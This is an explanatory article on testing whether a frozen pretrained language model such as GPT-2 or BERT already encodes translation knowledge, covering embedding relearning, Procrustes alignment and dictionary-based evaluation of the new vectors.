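# Testing whether a frozen pretrained language model already encodes translation knowledge

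## What the question means and which parts of a language model it concerns

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, given the text before it. Developers make one by showing a neural network a large amount of text and adjusting its parameters, the numbers it computes with, until its predictions improve. Some models learn from many languages, such as Google's Gemini, which learned from 140 (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*), and others learn almost entirely from one. Researchers can adapt an English model to a second language with little change. They keep the network as it is, set its English vocabulary aside and train a new set of word vectors on text in the other language. De Vries and Nissim (2020), in *As Good as New*, did this with GPT-2, an English model from OpenAI. Many of the new Italian and Dutch vectors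 ended up close to those of their English translations, although nobody had given the model a dictionary. The English model may have contained the translations all along, but two other explanations also fit this result. Telling the three apart requires some knowledge of what is stored where in the model.

The question matters partly for AI safety. In 2020 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a model trained on plenty of English and plenty of Klingon (standing in for an alien language), with no translations between the two and no bilingual speakers to ask. The model becomes fluent in both, and in some sense it has learned a great deal about what Klingon expressions mean. Yet Christiano saw no clear way to train it to translate, because a person who speaks no Klingon cannot judge which of two English translations is better. He expected this problem to become common as models learn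 things that none of their human overseers know. One possible response is to look for the translations inside the model.

### From a sentence to a prediction

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary list. GPT-2's list has about 50,000 entries. Most English words stay whole, but words in other languages are often split. Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words, including three for *Trägheit* ("inertia"). A word split into three tokens has no single vector to compare with an English word's vector, which is a good reason to build a new vocabulary when moving a model to a new language.

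The model then uses each token number to look up a row in a large table, the embedding matrix. The row is the token embedding, a list of 768 numbers in the small version of GPT-2 and 1,024 in the medium one. The row for "it" is the same in every sentence. Most models of this kind also add information about the token's position.

The vectors now enter the transformer body, the stack of layers between the input embeddings and the output layer. Small GPT-2 has 12 layers and the largest GPT-3 has 96. Each layer contains an attention step, which mixes information from other positions into the current one, and a feedforward network, which processes each position separately. Both add their results to the vector at that position. The vector at a given position after a given layer is called a hidden state, and unlike the embedding, it depends on context. By the middle of the stack, the hidden state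 at "it" probably contains information from both "chicken" and "road". In a model that processes text from left to right, this hidden state cannot establish which of the two "it" refers to, because the deciding word, "tired", comes later.

At the end, the output layer compares the last hidden state with one vector for every item in the vocabulary. Each comparison gives a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. After "because it was too", a good model should give substantial probability to "tired" and "wide", and almost none to "of".

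Many models use the same table for input and output, which is called weight tying. The row that represents "chicken" in the input is also the vector that the last hidden state has to match for the model to predict "chicken". The output step is then *u = hEᵀ*, where *h* is the last hidden state, *E* is the embedding matrix, ᵀ is the transpose (rows and columns swapped) and *u* is the list of scores. GPT-2 ties its weights. According to the overview in *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 do too, while DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and OLMo 2 keep separate tables.

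Only the parameters at the two ends of the model belong to particular vocabulary items. The layers between them have no row for "chicken". If they store the fact that *pollo* means "chicken", they have to store it as a computation that turns one sort of vector into another, which can't simply be looked up. Meaning doesn't have to be stored in the embeddings either. *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings* (2025) trained models of up to half a billion parameters with fixed input vectors that were made from the visual form of written characters and carried no meaning, and the models still learned. These embeddings did little more than identify the tokens, so whatever the models learned about word meanings had to be stored elsewhere.

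### Training, perplexity and freezing

Pretraining sets all of these numbers. At each position in the training text, the model assigns a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next. Its loss there is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* falls. Training adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss. Models such as GPT-2 are trained this way. BERT, an earlier Google model used in many of the same experiments, is instead trained to predict masked (hidden) words from the words on both sides, so "tired" can help the model predict "it".

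Perplexity turns the same probabilities into a score on text the model has not seen. For *n* tokens with probabilities *p₁* to *pₙ*,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. The model's uncertainty was about the same as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Jurafsky and Martin warn that perplexity depends heavily on the tokenizer, so comparing a Dutch model that has a Dutch vocabulary with an English model that has an English one is not very informative. Perplexity also doesn't measure translation, because a model could predict Dutch very well with Dutch vectors that are far from their English counterparts.

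Freezing part of a model means leaving its parameters unchanged during training. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (Zhong and Andreas, 2024) divides the model into input embeddings *E*, a body *F* and an output layer *U*. Full training adjusts all three to minimise the loss, while embedding-only training adjusts *E* and *U* and keeps *F* frozen. With tied weights, *E* and *U* are the same matrix, so embedding-only training adjusts only that matrix.

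A frozen body still computes hidden states for every sentence, and the training signal has to travel back through all of it to reach the input embeddings. This is why de Vries and Nissim found that relearning the embeddings took nearly as much computation as training the whole model. The embeddings are also large. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens with 768 numbers each has about 23 million adjustable numbers. What counts as "frozen" can also vary. In *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations*, Artetxe, Ruder and Yogatama (2019) first kept the English position vectors of BERT-style models and then, in a variant, trained new ones for the second language. The new vectors can adjust to a different word order, but slightly less of the English model remains in place.

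### Measuring whether two vectors are close

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

where *a · b* is the dot product (multiply matching entries and add them up) and |*a*| is the length of *a*. It runs from 1 for vectors that point the same way, through 0 for vectors at right angles, to −1 for opposites. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine of 1 although one is twice as long as the other. The dot product alone would favour long vectors, as the lecture slides by Singh (2024), in *Natural Language Processing*, point out, and in language models that is a real nuisance because a token's vector length varies with how common the token is.

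A word's nearest neighbour in another language is the word in that language whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to its own. Every word has a nearest neighbour, even if the match is poor, so finding one doesn't show that the model encodes translation knowledge. Researchers therefore measure how often the nearest neighbour is a correct translation. One such measure is precision at 1, the share of test words whose nearest neighbour is listed as a translation in a bilingual dictionary.

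This assumes that the two sets of vectors share a coordinate system, but vectors from separate training runs generally do not. Suppose one run, on English, puts "dog" at (1, 0) and "cat" at (0, 1), while another, on Italian, puts *cane* ("dog") at (0, 1) and *gatto* ("cat") at (−1, 0). The nearest Italian neighbour of "cat" is then *cane*, but rotating the English vectors a quarter turn counterclockwise would match each word with its translation.

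A linear map can make such corrections by multiplying every vector of one space by the same matrix *W*, which can rotate, stretch and skew the whole space but cannot move words one at a time. Ruder, Vulić and Søgaard (2017), in *A Survey of Cross-lingual Word Embedding Models*, credit the influential version to Tomas Mikolov and colleagues. In 2013 they took the 5,000 most frequent words of one language and fitted *W* to bring the words' vectors as close as possible to those of their translations. This worked because groups of related words, such as numbers or animals, are arranged similarly in the English and Spanish spaces.

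The most common refinement allows only rotations and reflections. Put the vectors of the first language's dictionary words in the rows of a matrix *X* and their translations' vectors in the same rows of *Y*. The orthogonal map, or Procrustes map, is the solution to

minimise ‖XW − Y‖ subject to WᵀW = I,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries and *I* is the identity matrix. The problem has an exact answer. Since an orthogonal *W* leaves lengths alone, the squared distance equals ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² minus twice the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of WᵀXᵀY. Only that last term depends on *W*, so the task is to make the trace as large as possible. Factor XᵀY by singular value decomposition into USVᵀ, with *U* and *V* orthogonal and *S* diagonal with no negative entries. The trace becomes that of (VᵀWᵀU)S. The matrix in brackets is itself orthogonal, so none of its entries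 exceeds 1, and the trace is greatest when that matrix is the identity. That gives

W = UVᵀ.

Because the map preserves every length and angle, each word keeps its neighbours within its own language, and a good fit cannot come from moving hard-to-match words closer together. But fitting a map this way uses known translations, so a fair test has to use word pairs that were left out of the fitting.

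Separate training scrambles the coordinates of embeddings, even within English. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, one with tied weights and one without. The average cosine between a token's vector in the tied matrix and its vector in the other model's output matrix was 0.014, close to zero. An orthogonal map raised it to 0.669. Relearned embeddings need no such map because they have to work with the same frozen body as the English vectors, which, de Vries and Nissim argue, puts both in the same space. This does not yet explain why *cane* should end up beside "dog" rather than somewhere else in that space that works equally well.

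In the same comparison, after the best unrestricted linear map was applied, the tied matrix resembled the untied model's output vectors (average cosine 0.719) much more than its input vectors (0.525). Lopardo and colleagues traced this to early training, when the training signal from the output end dominates. They studied only ordinary pretraining, but if the same thing happens when a vocabulary is relearned, an Italian vector that ends up near an English one in a tied model like GPT-2 mostly reflects how the model predicts the two words, and less how it processes them as input. In an untied model, the experimenter has to choose which table to compare. This choice matters because a token's input and output vectors can be very different. In the untied OLMo model, their average cosine was 0.012.

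### Three readings of "the model encodes translation knowledge"

On the first reading, stored translations, the frozen parameters already link particular words of the two languages, such as "dog" and *cane*, and the test only reveals these links. The model may well have learned them during pretraining, since Jurafsky and Martin note that the web text used for pretraining is likely to contain translations of sentences between languages. A model that never saw Italian would have no such links, so the new vectors should match their translations no more often than chance, except for names, numbers and words that English has borrowed. If they match well anyway, stored translations cannot explain the result for that model.

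On the second reading, shared structure, the body contains patterns of meaning and grammar that a second language can use, but it stores no word pairs. This idea relies on the distributional hypothesis, an old proposal in linguistics that words used in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. *Cane* appears near Italian words for barking, leads and walks. If the body has learned from English how to process a word used in such contexts, the vector that best predicts Italian text will be one the body processes much as it does "dog". Artetxe and colleagues defend a version of this view, concluding that deep models trained on one language "learn some abstractions that generalize across languages". De Vries and Nissim are a little more cautious and call the English layers "at least partially language-independent".

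Shared structure predicts that a model with no exposure to Italian will still produce many correct neighbours. It also predicts worse matches for languages that organise their sentences very differently from English, and for words that dictionaries treat as equivalents but speakers use differently.

On the third reading, the matching is learned during the test itself. The new embeddings, with their millions of adjustable numbers, learn it from the second-language text, and the pretrained body contributes little beyond being a transformer. An experiment by Zhong and Andreas makes this plausible. They took transformers with random bodies, froze those bodies, and trained only the embeddings and output layer. The models reached 100% accuracy on four tasks, including adding ten-digit numbers and checking whether parentheses balance. The random bodies had not learned addition, but training had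 found an encoding of the digits under which their computation gave the right sums.

However, a small random transformer memorised only 4.5% of arbitrary associations, while a fully trained one of the same size memorised 80.5%. Random models trained on children's stories wrote text that was grammatical but largely nonsensical. None of these tasks involved matching two vocabularies. The result makes the third reading a real possibility but does not confirm it.

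A less extreme case comes from tests of whether a model represents semantic roles, meaning who did what to whom in a sentence. An experiment in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) first froze the transformer layers but let the embeddings change. In the two larger models, the gap that seemed to measure the layers' contribution was 12 to 19 points of F1, a standard accuracy score. When every token embedding except that of one separator symbol was also frozen, the gap fell to 3 or 4 points, though it was still statistically significant. Most of what had looked like knowledge in the frozen layers therefore depended on letting the embeddings change, and embedding relearning lets all of them change.

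The third reading and shared structure both predict successful matching for a model that never saw the second language. Keeping Italian out of the pretraining data can therefore rule out stored translations, but it cannot decide between the other two readings. To decide between them, an experimenter can replace the pretrained body with a frozen random one, train English embeddings and then Italian embeddings on it, and compare the two sets. If the third reading is right in its pure form, translations should still end up close together. If shared structure is right, most of the matches should disappear, because the random body has learned nothing from English for Italian to reuse.

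The answer may also differ from word to word. A model whose "English" training text included a few thousand Italian sentences might have stored links for *ciao* and *pizza*, but still have to match *sebbene* to "although" from the word's grammatical behaviour alone.

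## Training a new vocabulary while the model stays frozen

Embedding relearning is the experiment that gave GPT-2 its Italian and Dutch vectors. It needs a trained model and a large amount of text in a second language, but no dictionary and no translated sentences. It has five steps:

1. Build a tokenizer from text in the second language. De Vries and Nissim used vocabularies of 30,000 tokens. A much smaller vocabulary would split too many words, and a much larger one would contain tokens so rare that they get little training.
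2. Give each new token a vector of starting values, often random numbers.
3. Freeze the transformer body.
4. Train the new vectors on text in the second language alone, using the same task as in pretraining.
5. Keep checking the loss on text set aside for the purpose, and stop when it no longer falls. With small GPT-2 this took one or two passes through the training text.

For small GPT-2, the new table has about 23 million numbers to train, compared with about 39 million in the English table it replaces. The frozen body has about 85 million, so a little over a fifth of the resulting model is new.

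### How the training signal reaches the new vectors

Although the training text contains no English, the new vectors should end up near the English ones because of how the loss changes them.

Suppose the next word in an Italian text is *cane* ("dog"), and the body has computed the last hidden state *h*. Let *e_v* be the output vector of token *v*, and *p_v* the probability that the model gives it. The derivative of the loss *L* = −log *p_cane* with respect to each output vector is

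∂L/∂e_v = (p_v − y_v) h,

where *y_v* is 1 for *cane* and 0 for every other token. Training takes a small step in the opposite direction. If the model gave *cane* a probability of 0.1 and *gatto* ("cat") a probability of 0.3, the step adds 0.9*ηh* to the vector for *cane* and subtracts 0.3*ηh* from the one for *gatto*, where *η* is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the steps.

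After many such steps, the vector for *cane* points towards the hidden states that the body tends to produce just before *cane*. Pretraining set the vector for *dog* by the same rule, so if the body produces similar hidden states before both words, their vectors should point in similar directions.

That is a big "if", because the body computes these hidden states from the new Italian vectors, which start out meaningless. They have to improve too, through the input end of the model. For an input vector *x* and a body of 12 layers, the chain rule gives

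∂L/∂x = J₁ᵀ J₂ᵀ ⋯ J₁₂ᵀ ∂L/∂h.

Each *J* is a Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives that records how a layer's output changes when its input changes slightly. Attention adds similar terms for the other positions in the text. The layers' parameters are fixed, so the layers can't adapt to Italian as they could in ordinary training, and training can only find input vectors that the existing layers process well. If moving the input in some direction doesn't change the body's output, the product is zero in that direction and the vector doesn't move along it. If moving in a direction makes the body assign a higher probability to a plural verb, the vector for *cani* ("dogs") will move that way whenever a plural verb follows.

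Neither formula refers to "dog". Placing *cane* near "dog" works because of what the body learned from English, but other placements might work just as well. Training can also settle on a poor arrangement, since no Italian vector can improve much until many of the others have. Artetxe and colleagues had this problem with Greek, Thai and Swahili when they trained new position vectors along with the new token vectors. Some runs ended badly, so they trained three times for each of these languages and kept the best result.

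The vectors can also pick up information that the frozen layers already contain. In *Token Distillation*, Dobler, Elliott and de Melo (2025) gave single new tokens to words that a tokenizer splits, such as *palatable*, which becomes *pal*, *at* and *able*. They trained only the new token's input vector, using at most 25 short snippets of text per word, so that the frozen model's later hidden states would match those it computes from the word's original pieces. On biomedical questions, eight models scored 66.5 on average with the original tokens and 57.5 with random vectors for the new ones. Averaging the vectors of the pieces gave 60.8, ordinary next-token training of the new vectors 63.0, and matching the hidden states 64.6. Dobler and colleagues argue that the meaning of such a word is mostly in the layers, which assemble it from the pieces, so averaging the pieces' vectors misses it. The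 snippets also supply some information, but matching the hidden states worked better than next-token training on the same snippets.

These models had learned the word *palatable* before the experiment. If a model had learned some Italian from its pretraining text, that knowledge could contribute to the vector for *cane* in the same way, and the result would look like a translation learned from scratch.

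### From an English BERT to other languages

Artetxe and colleagues tested embedding relearning with BERT in four steps. First they pretrained a BERT on English Wikipedia. Next they froze its body and, separately for each new language, learned 32,000 new token vectors from that language's Wikipedia. They then put the English vectors back, froze them, and trained the body on a task with English examples. Finally they swapped in the other language's vectors and tested the model on the same task in that language. Pretraining took 250,000 updates on 64 of Google's TPUv3 chips, and each new language took another 250,000.

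This measures alignment without looking up nearest neighbours. The body learned the task from English vectors only, so it can do the task in Greek only if it processes Greek vectors much as it processes English ones.

One task was XNLI, in which the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A random guess is right a third of the time. Another task was XQuAD, which Artetxe and colleagues created for the study. It has 1,190 questions about 240 paragraphs, translated by professionals into ten languages. The model has to mark the answer in the paragraph, and the F1 score measures how much the marked words overlap with the correct ones.

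Artetxe and colleagues compared the relearned models with two alternatives. The first was a joint model whose body learned both English and one other language from the start, again with a separate 32,000-token vocabulary for each. The second used static word vectors, which come from a simpler method without a transformer. They trained these vectors separately for each language, rotated them into the English space with an orthogonal map, and then trained an English BERT on top of them.

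| Model | XNLI accuracy (%) | XQuAD F1 |
|---|---|---|
| New token embeddings only | 67.8 | 61.1 |
| With new position vectors | 69.1 | 56.8 |
| With position vectors and noise in task training | 70.0 | 57.8 |
| With position vectors, noise and adapters | 69.5 | 66.8 |
| Joint model | 71.1 | 67.0 |
| Mapped static vectors | 60.1 | 39.5 |

These averages include English, on which the models differ little. Without English, the XNLI averages are about 66.7 for new token embeddings, 70.3 for the joint model and 58.5 for the mapped static vectors. A body trained only on English therefore came within four points of one trained on both languages. Each figure comes from a single run, so differences of about a point may be noise.

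Artetxe and colleagues worried that a model might do well on XNLI by recognising individual words. This worry seems justified. The mapped static vectors did best on classifying documents by topic, where a few keywords can be enough. On XQuAD, which requires finding a passage in a longer text, they scored 27.5 points below the joint model, while the relearned vectors scored only 5.9 points below it.

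The table also includes adapters, small trainable layers inserted between the frozen ones. They almost closed the gap on XQuAD, but they also change what the model computes, so their results are weaker evidence about what the English body contained. With new position vectors, the models scored only 16.2 F1 on XQuAD in Turkish and 19.3 in Hindi, although the same pretrained models reached 66.0% and 61.1% on XNLI in those languages. New vectors can apparently carry enough meaning for a model to compare two sentences, but not enough information for a task that depends more on structure.

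To find out what kind of knowledge carries over, Artetxe and colleagues also reversed the direction. They pretrained models on other languages, froze the bodies and learned English vectors, using three million sentences for each stage. They then tested the resulting models on English meaning and grammar. One test of meaning asks whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. The model pretrained on English got 59.1% right and the one transferred from Bulgarian got 56.9%. Guessing gives 50%, so the English model was only 9.1 points above chance, and the small gap between the two models is weak evidence of successful transfer. On a second test, which compares a model's judgements of word similarity with people's, the correlation was 0.459 for the English model and 0.289 for the Bulgarian one.

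Losses were larger on the grammar tests, where the model had to choose the correct sentence from two English sentences that differ in one word, and guessing gives 50%. On subject-verb agreement, accuracy fell from 86.5% for the English model to an average of 62.7% for the transferred models. On reflexives such as "himself", it fell from 79.2% to an average of 63.7%. Artetxe and colleagues conclude that grammatical patterns are harder to transfer than meaning.

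Their detailed results include a model with a body pretrained on English, for which they discarded the original vectors and learned new English ones. It scored 58.2% on agreement and 60.2% on reflexives, below the average for the transferred models. The model with a Russian body did best on agreement, at 73.6%. A difference between languages can't explain the English model's loss. Relearning the vocabulary from three million sentences apparently removed most of the model's command of English agreement, so the test is weak evidence about whether a Spanish or Russian body contains grammar that English can use.

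### GPT-2 in Italian and Dutch

GPT-2, unlike BERT, can generate text, which makes the errors of a model with a relearned vocabulary easier to see. De Vries and Nissim trained the Italian token vectors on 2.8 GB of Wikipedia and 11 GB of other web text, and the Dutch vectors on about 13 GB from Wikipedia, newspapers, books and news sites. They initialized the vectors with random values. Because GPT-2 has tied weights, each language's new vectors served as both the input and output embeddings.

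The small model reached a perplexity of 44.2 on Italian test text and 48.9 on Dutch, but the two figures are not comparable because the vocabularies differ. Comparisons within Italian are fairer, because de Vries and Nissim took their Italian vocabulary from GePpeTto, an earlier Italian model of the same size trained from scratch. GePpeTto's perplexity was 106.8, more than twice the small model's.

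Freezing the body also worked much better than training everything at once. When De Vries and Nissim gave the English model new random vectors and trained all of it for about as long as their complete procedure, perplexity was 193.2 for Italian and 219.3 for Dutch. While the vectors are still random, the training signal reaching the body is mostly noise and can overwrite what the body learned from English. When they unfroze the body only after relearning the vectors, perplexity improved slightly for Italian, from 44.2 to 42.5, and more for Dutch, from 48.9 to 39.6. Dutch is more closely related to English, so one might have expected the body to need less adjustment for it.

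The medium model should have done better than the small one but did much worse, with perplexities of 81.2 for Italian and 185.0 for Dutch. De Vries and Nissim suggest that they stopped training too early or that training had settled on a poor arrangement of the word vectors. The second explanation has some support, because the same frozen layers reached 42.5 for Italian and 44.7 for Dutch when training started from vectors converted from the small model. Better vectors therefore existed than those found by training from random values.

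The small model's sentences contain errors that look English. In Dutch subordinate clauses the verb goes to the end, but the model wrote *dat mensen van mijn generatie zijn zo boos* ("that people of my generation are so angry"), with *zijn* where English has "are". In Italian it sometimes used a masculine form with a feminine noun, as in *la prima parte del film venne distribuito*, which should end in *distribuita*. It also wrote *di la* for "of the", which Italian contracts to *della*.

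But it got other differences from English right. It put the adjective after the noun in *vocabolo arabo* ("Arabic word") and used the article that Italian requires in *il suo nome*, literally "the his name". Since the body was frozen, the new vectors must have made this possible. De Vries and Nissim conclude that token embeddings contain grammatical information as well as meaning. This also limits how close the vectors of translations should be. A copy of the vector for "word" would be a poor vector for *vocabolo*, because different words tend to follow it. Even so, most of the 200 new tokens that De Vries and Nissim checked by hand for each language had a correct English neighbour.

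They then asked 24 native speakers of Italian and 15 of Dutch whether a person could have written each sentence. The raters answered by clicking anywhere on a bar from "no" to "yes". They judged 100 sentences from each model and 100 written by people, and gave about 3,500 ratings in all. In both languages, the sentences from the model with a frozen body scored significantly lower than those written by people. In Italian, the frozen model's sentences did not score significantly differently from those of GePpeTto or of the version with an unfrozen body. In Dutch, unfreezing the body improved the ratings significantly, which fits the larger drop in perplexity.

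These ratings show that a model body trained almost entirely on English, with only its vocabulary replaced, can produce Italian about as convincing as that of a model trained on Italian from the start. They measure how natural a sentence sounds, so they can't be used to determine whether *cane* has the right neighbour.

### Where the new vectors start

Both studies started from random vectors. Most later work uses better starting values to save a lot of training. In a test of translation knowledge, though, the starting values matter as much as the training, because they may already contain information about which words are translations of each other.

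The most common alternative to random values is to split the new token into pieces with the old tokenizer and start the new vector at the mean of the pieces' vectors. This needs no dictionary, but it puts every new token somewhere among the English ones, and similar spelling can put it close to its translation. If the old tokenizer splits Italian *importante* into *import* and *ante*, the new vector starts close to a piece that also occurs in "important". If it splits *cane* into *can* and *e*, the vector starts near an unrelated English verb. An experimenter who uses averages should therefore report results separately for words that resemble their translations, or at least count how many pairs already match before training.

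A bilingual dictionary gives a much bigger head start. Minixhofer, Paischer and Rekabsaz (2021), in *WECHSEL*, began with published static word vectors for English and the new language, and used a dictionary to fit an orthogonal map between them. This gave them a cosine similarity *s_xy* between each new token *x* and each English token *y*. They then set the starting vector of *x* to a weighted average of the model's own vectors for the ten most similar English tokens:

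e_x = Σ_y exp(s_xy/τ) e_y / Σ_y exp(s_xy/τ), with τ = 0.1.

The small *τ* gives most of the weight to the best matches. If *cane* had only two English neighbours, "dog" with a similarity of 0.8 and "puppy" with 0.6, "dog" would get 88% of the weight and "puppy" 12%.

Before any training, the nearest English token to the German *Sprichwort* was already "proverb", and the nearest to the French *héritage* was "legacy". A dictionary test then would mostly measure the dictionary and static vectors used for initialization. After training, it would still be hard to tell which matches the model had contributed. The method is meant to produce good models with little compute, so this isn't a flaw in it, and Minixhofer and colleagues then train the whole model anyway.

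Minixhofer and colleagues' comparison runs do include a period in which only the embeddings are trained, starting from random values, and the results look much worse than those of de Vries and Nissim. After 25,000 updates with a frozen body, a French GPT-2 had a perplexity of 68.0, compared with 26.0 for a model trained from scratch for equally long and 23.5 for one with the dictionary start. The body was then unfrozen for another 225,000 updates. At 250,000 updates in total, the model with the random start had a perplexity of 20.1, slightly better than the 20.5 of the model trained from scratch. The training schedule may explain the slow beginning. Minixhofer and colleagues fixed the length of the frozen period in advance and raised the learning rate gradually throughout it, whereas de Vries and Nissim kept training until the loss stopped falling.

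Researchers disagree more directly about starting from random values. Tran (2020), in *From English to Foreign Languages*, adapted BERT to six languages using starting vectors built from aligned static vectors or from translated sentences. When random values replaced the aligned static vectors, average XNLI accuracy fell from 70.0% to 59.7%, with the largest losses for Arabic (17.7 points) and Hindi (14.3) and the smallest for Vietnamese (4.7). A score for analysing sentence structure fell from 48.8 to 37.2. Artetxe and colleagues cite this as a finding that learning embeddings from random values does not work well, and contrast it with their own results. Tran replies in effect that their approach works but needs 64 TPUv3 chips.

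The two experiments are too different to contradict each other. Tran trained on a single graphics processor for less than a day, with 120,000 updates. Half of each batch was English, which leaves at most 1.7 billion tokens in the new language. The body was also free to change, so the random vectors could disturb it, as they seem to have disturbed GPT-2 when de Vries and Nissim left everything unfrozen. On XNLI, the random start still came close to a bilingual BERT trained from scratch for 400 hours (59.7% against 60.8%), and it beat that model on sentence structure (37.2 against 30.3).

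Random starts can work, but they need more training and sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to what the frozen body contains. If training from random values succeeds, that is good evidence that the matches came from the training and the frozen body, because there was no other source. A failure is much harder to interpret. For example, if nobody had tried a better start, the medium GPT-2 would have seemed to contain little that was useful for Italian.

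### Gemma 2 and other recent models

Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Tokenizer-Aware Cross-Lingual Adaptation of Decoder-Only LLMs through Embedding Relearning and Swapping*, applied the method to Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. They divided the languages into three groups, 212 from South East Asia, 392 from Africa and 170 from the Indian region, and trained one table for each group on 200 billion tokens of text. They kept the English tokens and initialized them with their old vectors, while the new tokens started from averages. The table makes up 22.5% of the smallest model's parameters and 3.8% of the largest model's.

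The gains were large for languages that Gemma 2 had handled badly. The smallest model's score for translating English into Lao, measured from 0 to 100 by overlap with a reference translation, rose from 9.5 to 39.0. Its score for Indonesian, which it already handled well, hardly changed (64.4 to 64.6). The largest model's average accuracy on school mathematics problems in 20 mostly low-resource languages rose from 22.4% to 32.2%. The new vectors almost certainly didn't teach the model arithmetic, so they must have made the questions easier for its existing layers to process.

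Jiang and colleagues also retrained whole models on the same data. Full retraining did better on translation, while embedding relearning did better on multiple-choice questions about a text. After both kinds of model had learned to follow instructions, full retraining had the higher average over all the multilingual tasks, at 52.5 against 43.5 for the largest model. Adding small trainable components to the attention layers raised the embedding-relearning average to 49.1. Embedding relearning did better in English, where the largest model scored 83.6% on questions about a text, compared with 79.5% after full retraining. The body stays frozen during the language training, which leaves less opportunity for forgetting.

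These results are impressive for a method that changes so little of the model, but they are weaker evidence about translation knowledge than the older experiments, mainly because the training text contains translation pairs as well as ordinary sentences. When an English sentence and its Lao translation appear together, the model can use the English words to predict the Lao ones. Training then adjusts the vectors to make this easier, which directly trains them to match the two vocabularies. When Jiang and colleagues trained without the pairs, translation scores fell significantly, and so did reading comprehension scores for languages with little data. Good performance in Lao may therefore reflect translations that the vectors learned during the experiment.

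Two other findings suggest that the method depends heavily on what the model already contains. When Jiang and colleagues started the smallest Gemma 2 with a table of random vectors, translation scores stayed below 10 even for languages with plenty of data. But the learning rate was only 0.00001, and random vectors have to change a lot, so a higher rate might have helped. The method also failed on the first-generation Gemma-2B, which has very limited abilities in languages other than English, until they trained the whole model on multilingual text. They conclude that a good initial multilingual ability is essential. The results with English BERT and GPT-2 don't fit that conclusion, at least if those models were trained on as little foreign text as their developers intended. However, Jiang and colleagues trained one table for more than a hundred languages at once, which is harder than training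 one for Italian or Dutch alone.

Other recent work starts from models that already process the languages in question and changes only how the tokenizer splits them. *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer* (2025) freezes everything except the input vectors of the new tokens, and trains those so that the model's internal representation of a stretch of text stays close to the one produced with the old tokenizer. The old version of the model supplies the training target, so the method can only pass on knowledge of the language that the model already has. *Modular Monolingual Adaptation using Pretrained Language Models* (2026) reverses the usual arrangement by freezing the new vectors and training the rest of the model, so the nearest neighbours of the new tokens reflect only where the experimenter placed those tokens.

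The largest embedding-only run in this group shows the limits of keeping the body frozen. In *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs*, Smith, Dakhran and colleagues (2026) at Liquid AI nearly doubled the vocabulary of a model with 8 billion parameters so that it would split text in languages such as Hindi, Vietnamese and Thai into fewer tokens. The new tokens' vectors started as averages of existing ones, and only these new vectors were trained, for 600 billion tokens. The team also froze the old tokens' vectors because they had drifted harmfully when trained with a frozen body.

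When Smith and colleagues switched the model to the new vocabulary, its average score across their benchmarks fell by 5.8 points. Training the new vectors recovered 4.8 of those points. Performance on English and computer code largely recovered at this stage. The languages that the new vocabulary was meant to help made their largest gains only after the researchers unfroze the body and trained the whole model on another 400 billion tokens.

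## Checking the new embeddings against a dictionary and by hand

Embedding relearning leaves two tables of vectors, one for English and one for the new language, so researchers can look up which tokens lie close together. A few good pairs are weak evidence, since a search through 30,000 tokens would probably find some in a bad table too. A dictionary test automatically scores a long list of words, while in a hand check people who know both languages judge a random sample. The two methods can give very different scores for the same vectors.

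### From a word list to a score

A dictionary test starts with a list of words in one language and their accepted translations in the other. The most widely used lists are the MUSE dictionaries. Conneau, Lample and colleagues made them with Facebook's internal translation tool for *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (2017), because many existing lists ignored that words can have several meanings. Each test has 1,500 words. For smaller languages, experimenters may have to build a list themselves. *Unsupervised Bilingual Lexicon Induction for Low Resource Languages* (2024) describes a Sinhala–English test with 1,562 pairs and an English–Tamil test with 1,155. The Tamil pairs are those from an existing dictionary whose words both appeared in the vocabularies.

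For each test word, the experimenter computes the cosine with every candidate in the other language and sorts the candidates from closest to farthest. There are 200,000 candidates in the MUSE test and 30,000 in a relearned GPT-2 table. Precision at 1 (P@1) is the share of test words whose closest candidate is a listed translation. P@5 and P@10 are the shares with a listed translation among the first five or ten candidates. Some studies instead report the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by the rank of each word's first correct translation. Suppose the correct translations of "dog", "bench" and "joke" rank first, second and fourth. P@1 is then 33%, P@5 is 100% and the mean reciprocal rank is 0.58. The mean reciprocal rank is never lower than P@1, so comparing one study's P@1 with another's mean reciprocal rank favours the second study.

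Scoring above chance is weak evidence that two vocabularies are aligned. A random guess among 30,000 candidates has a 1 in 30,000 chance of finding a single listed translation, so random guesses for 1,500 words would most likely produce no hits. A score of 2% would be 600 times chance level but still too low to call the vocabularies aligned. A more demanding comparison scores the same vectors against a shuffled dictionary, in which each test word has the translations of another word of similar frequency. Any hits against the shuffled dictionary come from something other than meaning, such as a tendency of common words to lie near other common words.

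Mapped static embeddings are a more useful comparison. Conneau and colleagues fitted an orthogonal map with a dictionary of 5,000 words. With plain cosine similarity, P@1 was 77.4% from English to Spanish, 68.4% to German, 47.0% to Russian and 22.1% to Esperanto. A relearned table that scored 60% would therefore be impressive for Russian but disappointing for Spanish. The map does have an advantage, because it was fitted using known translations.

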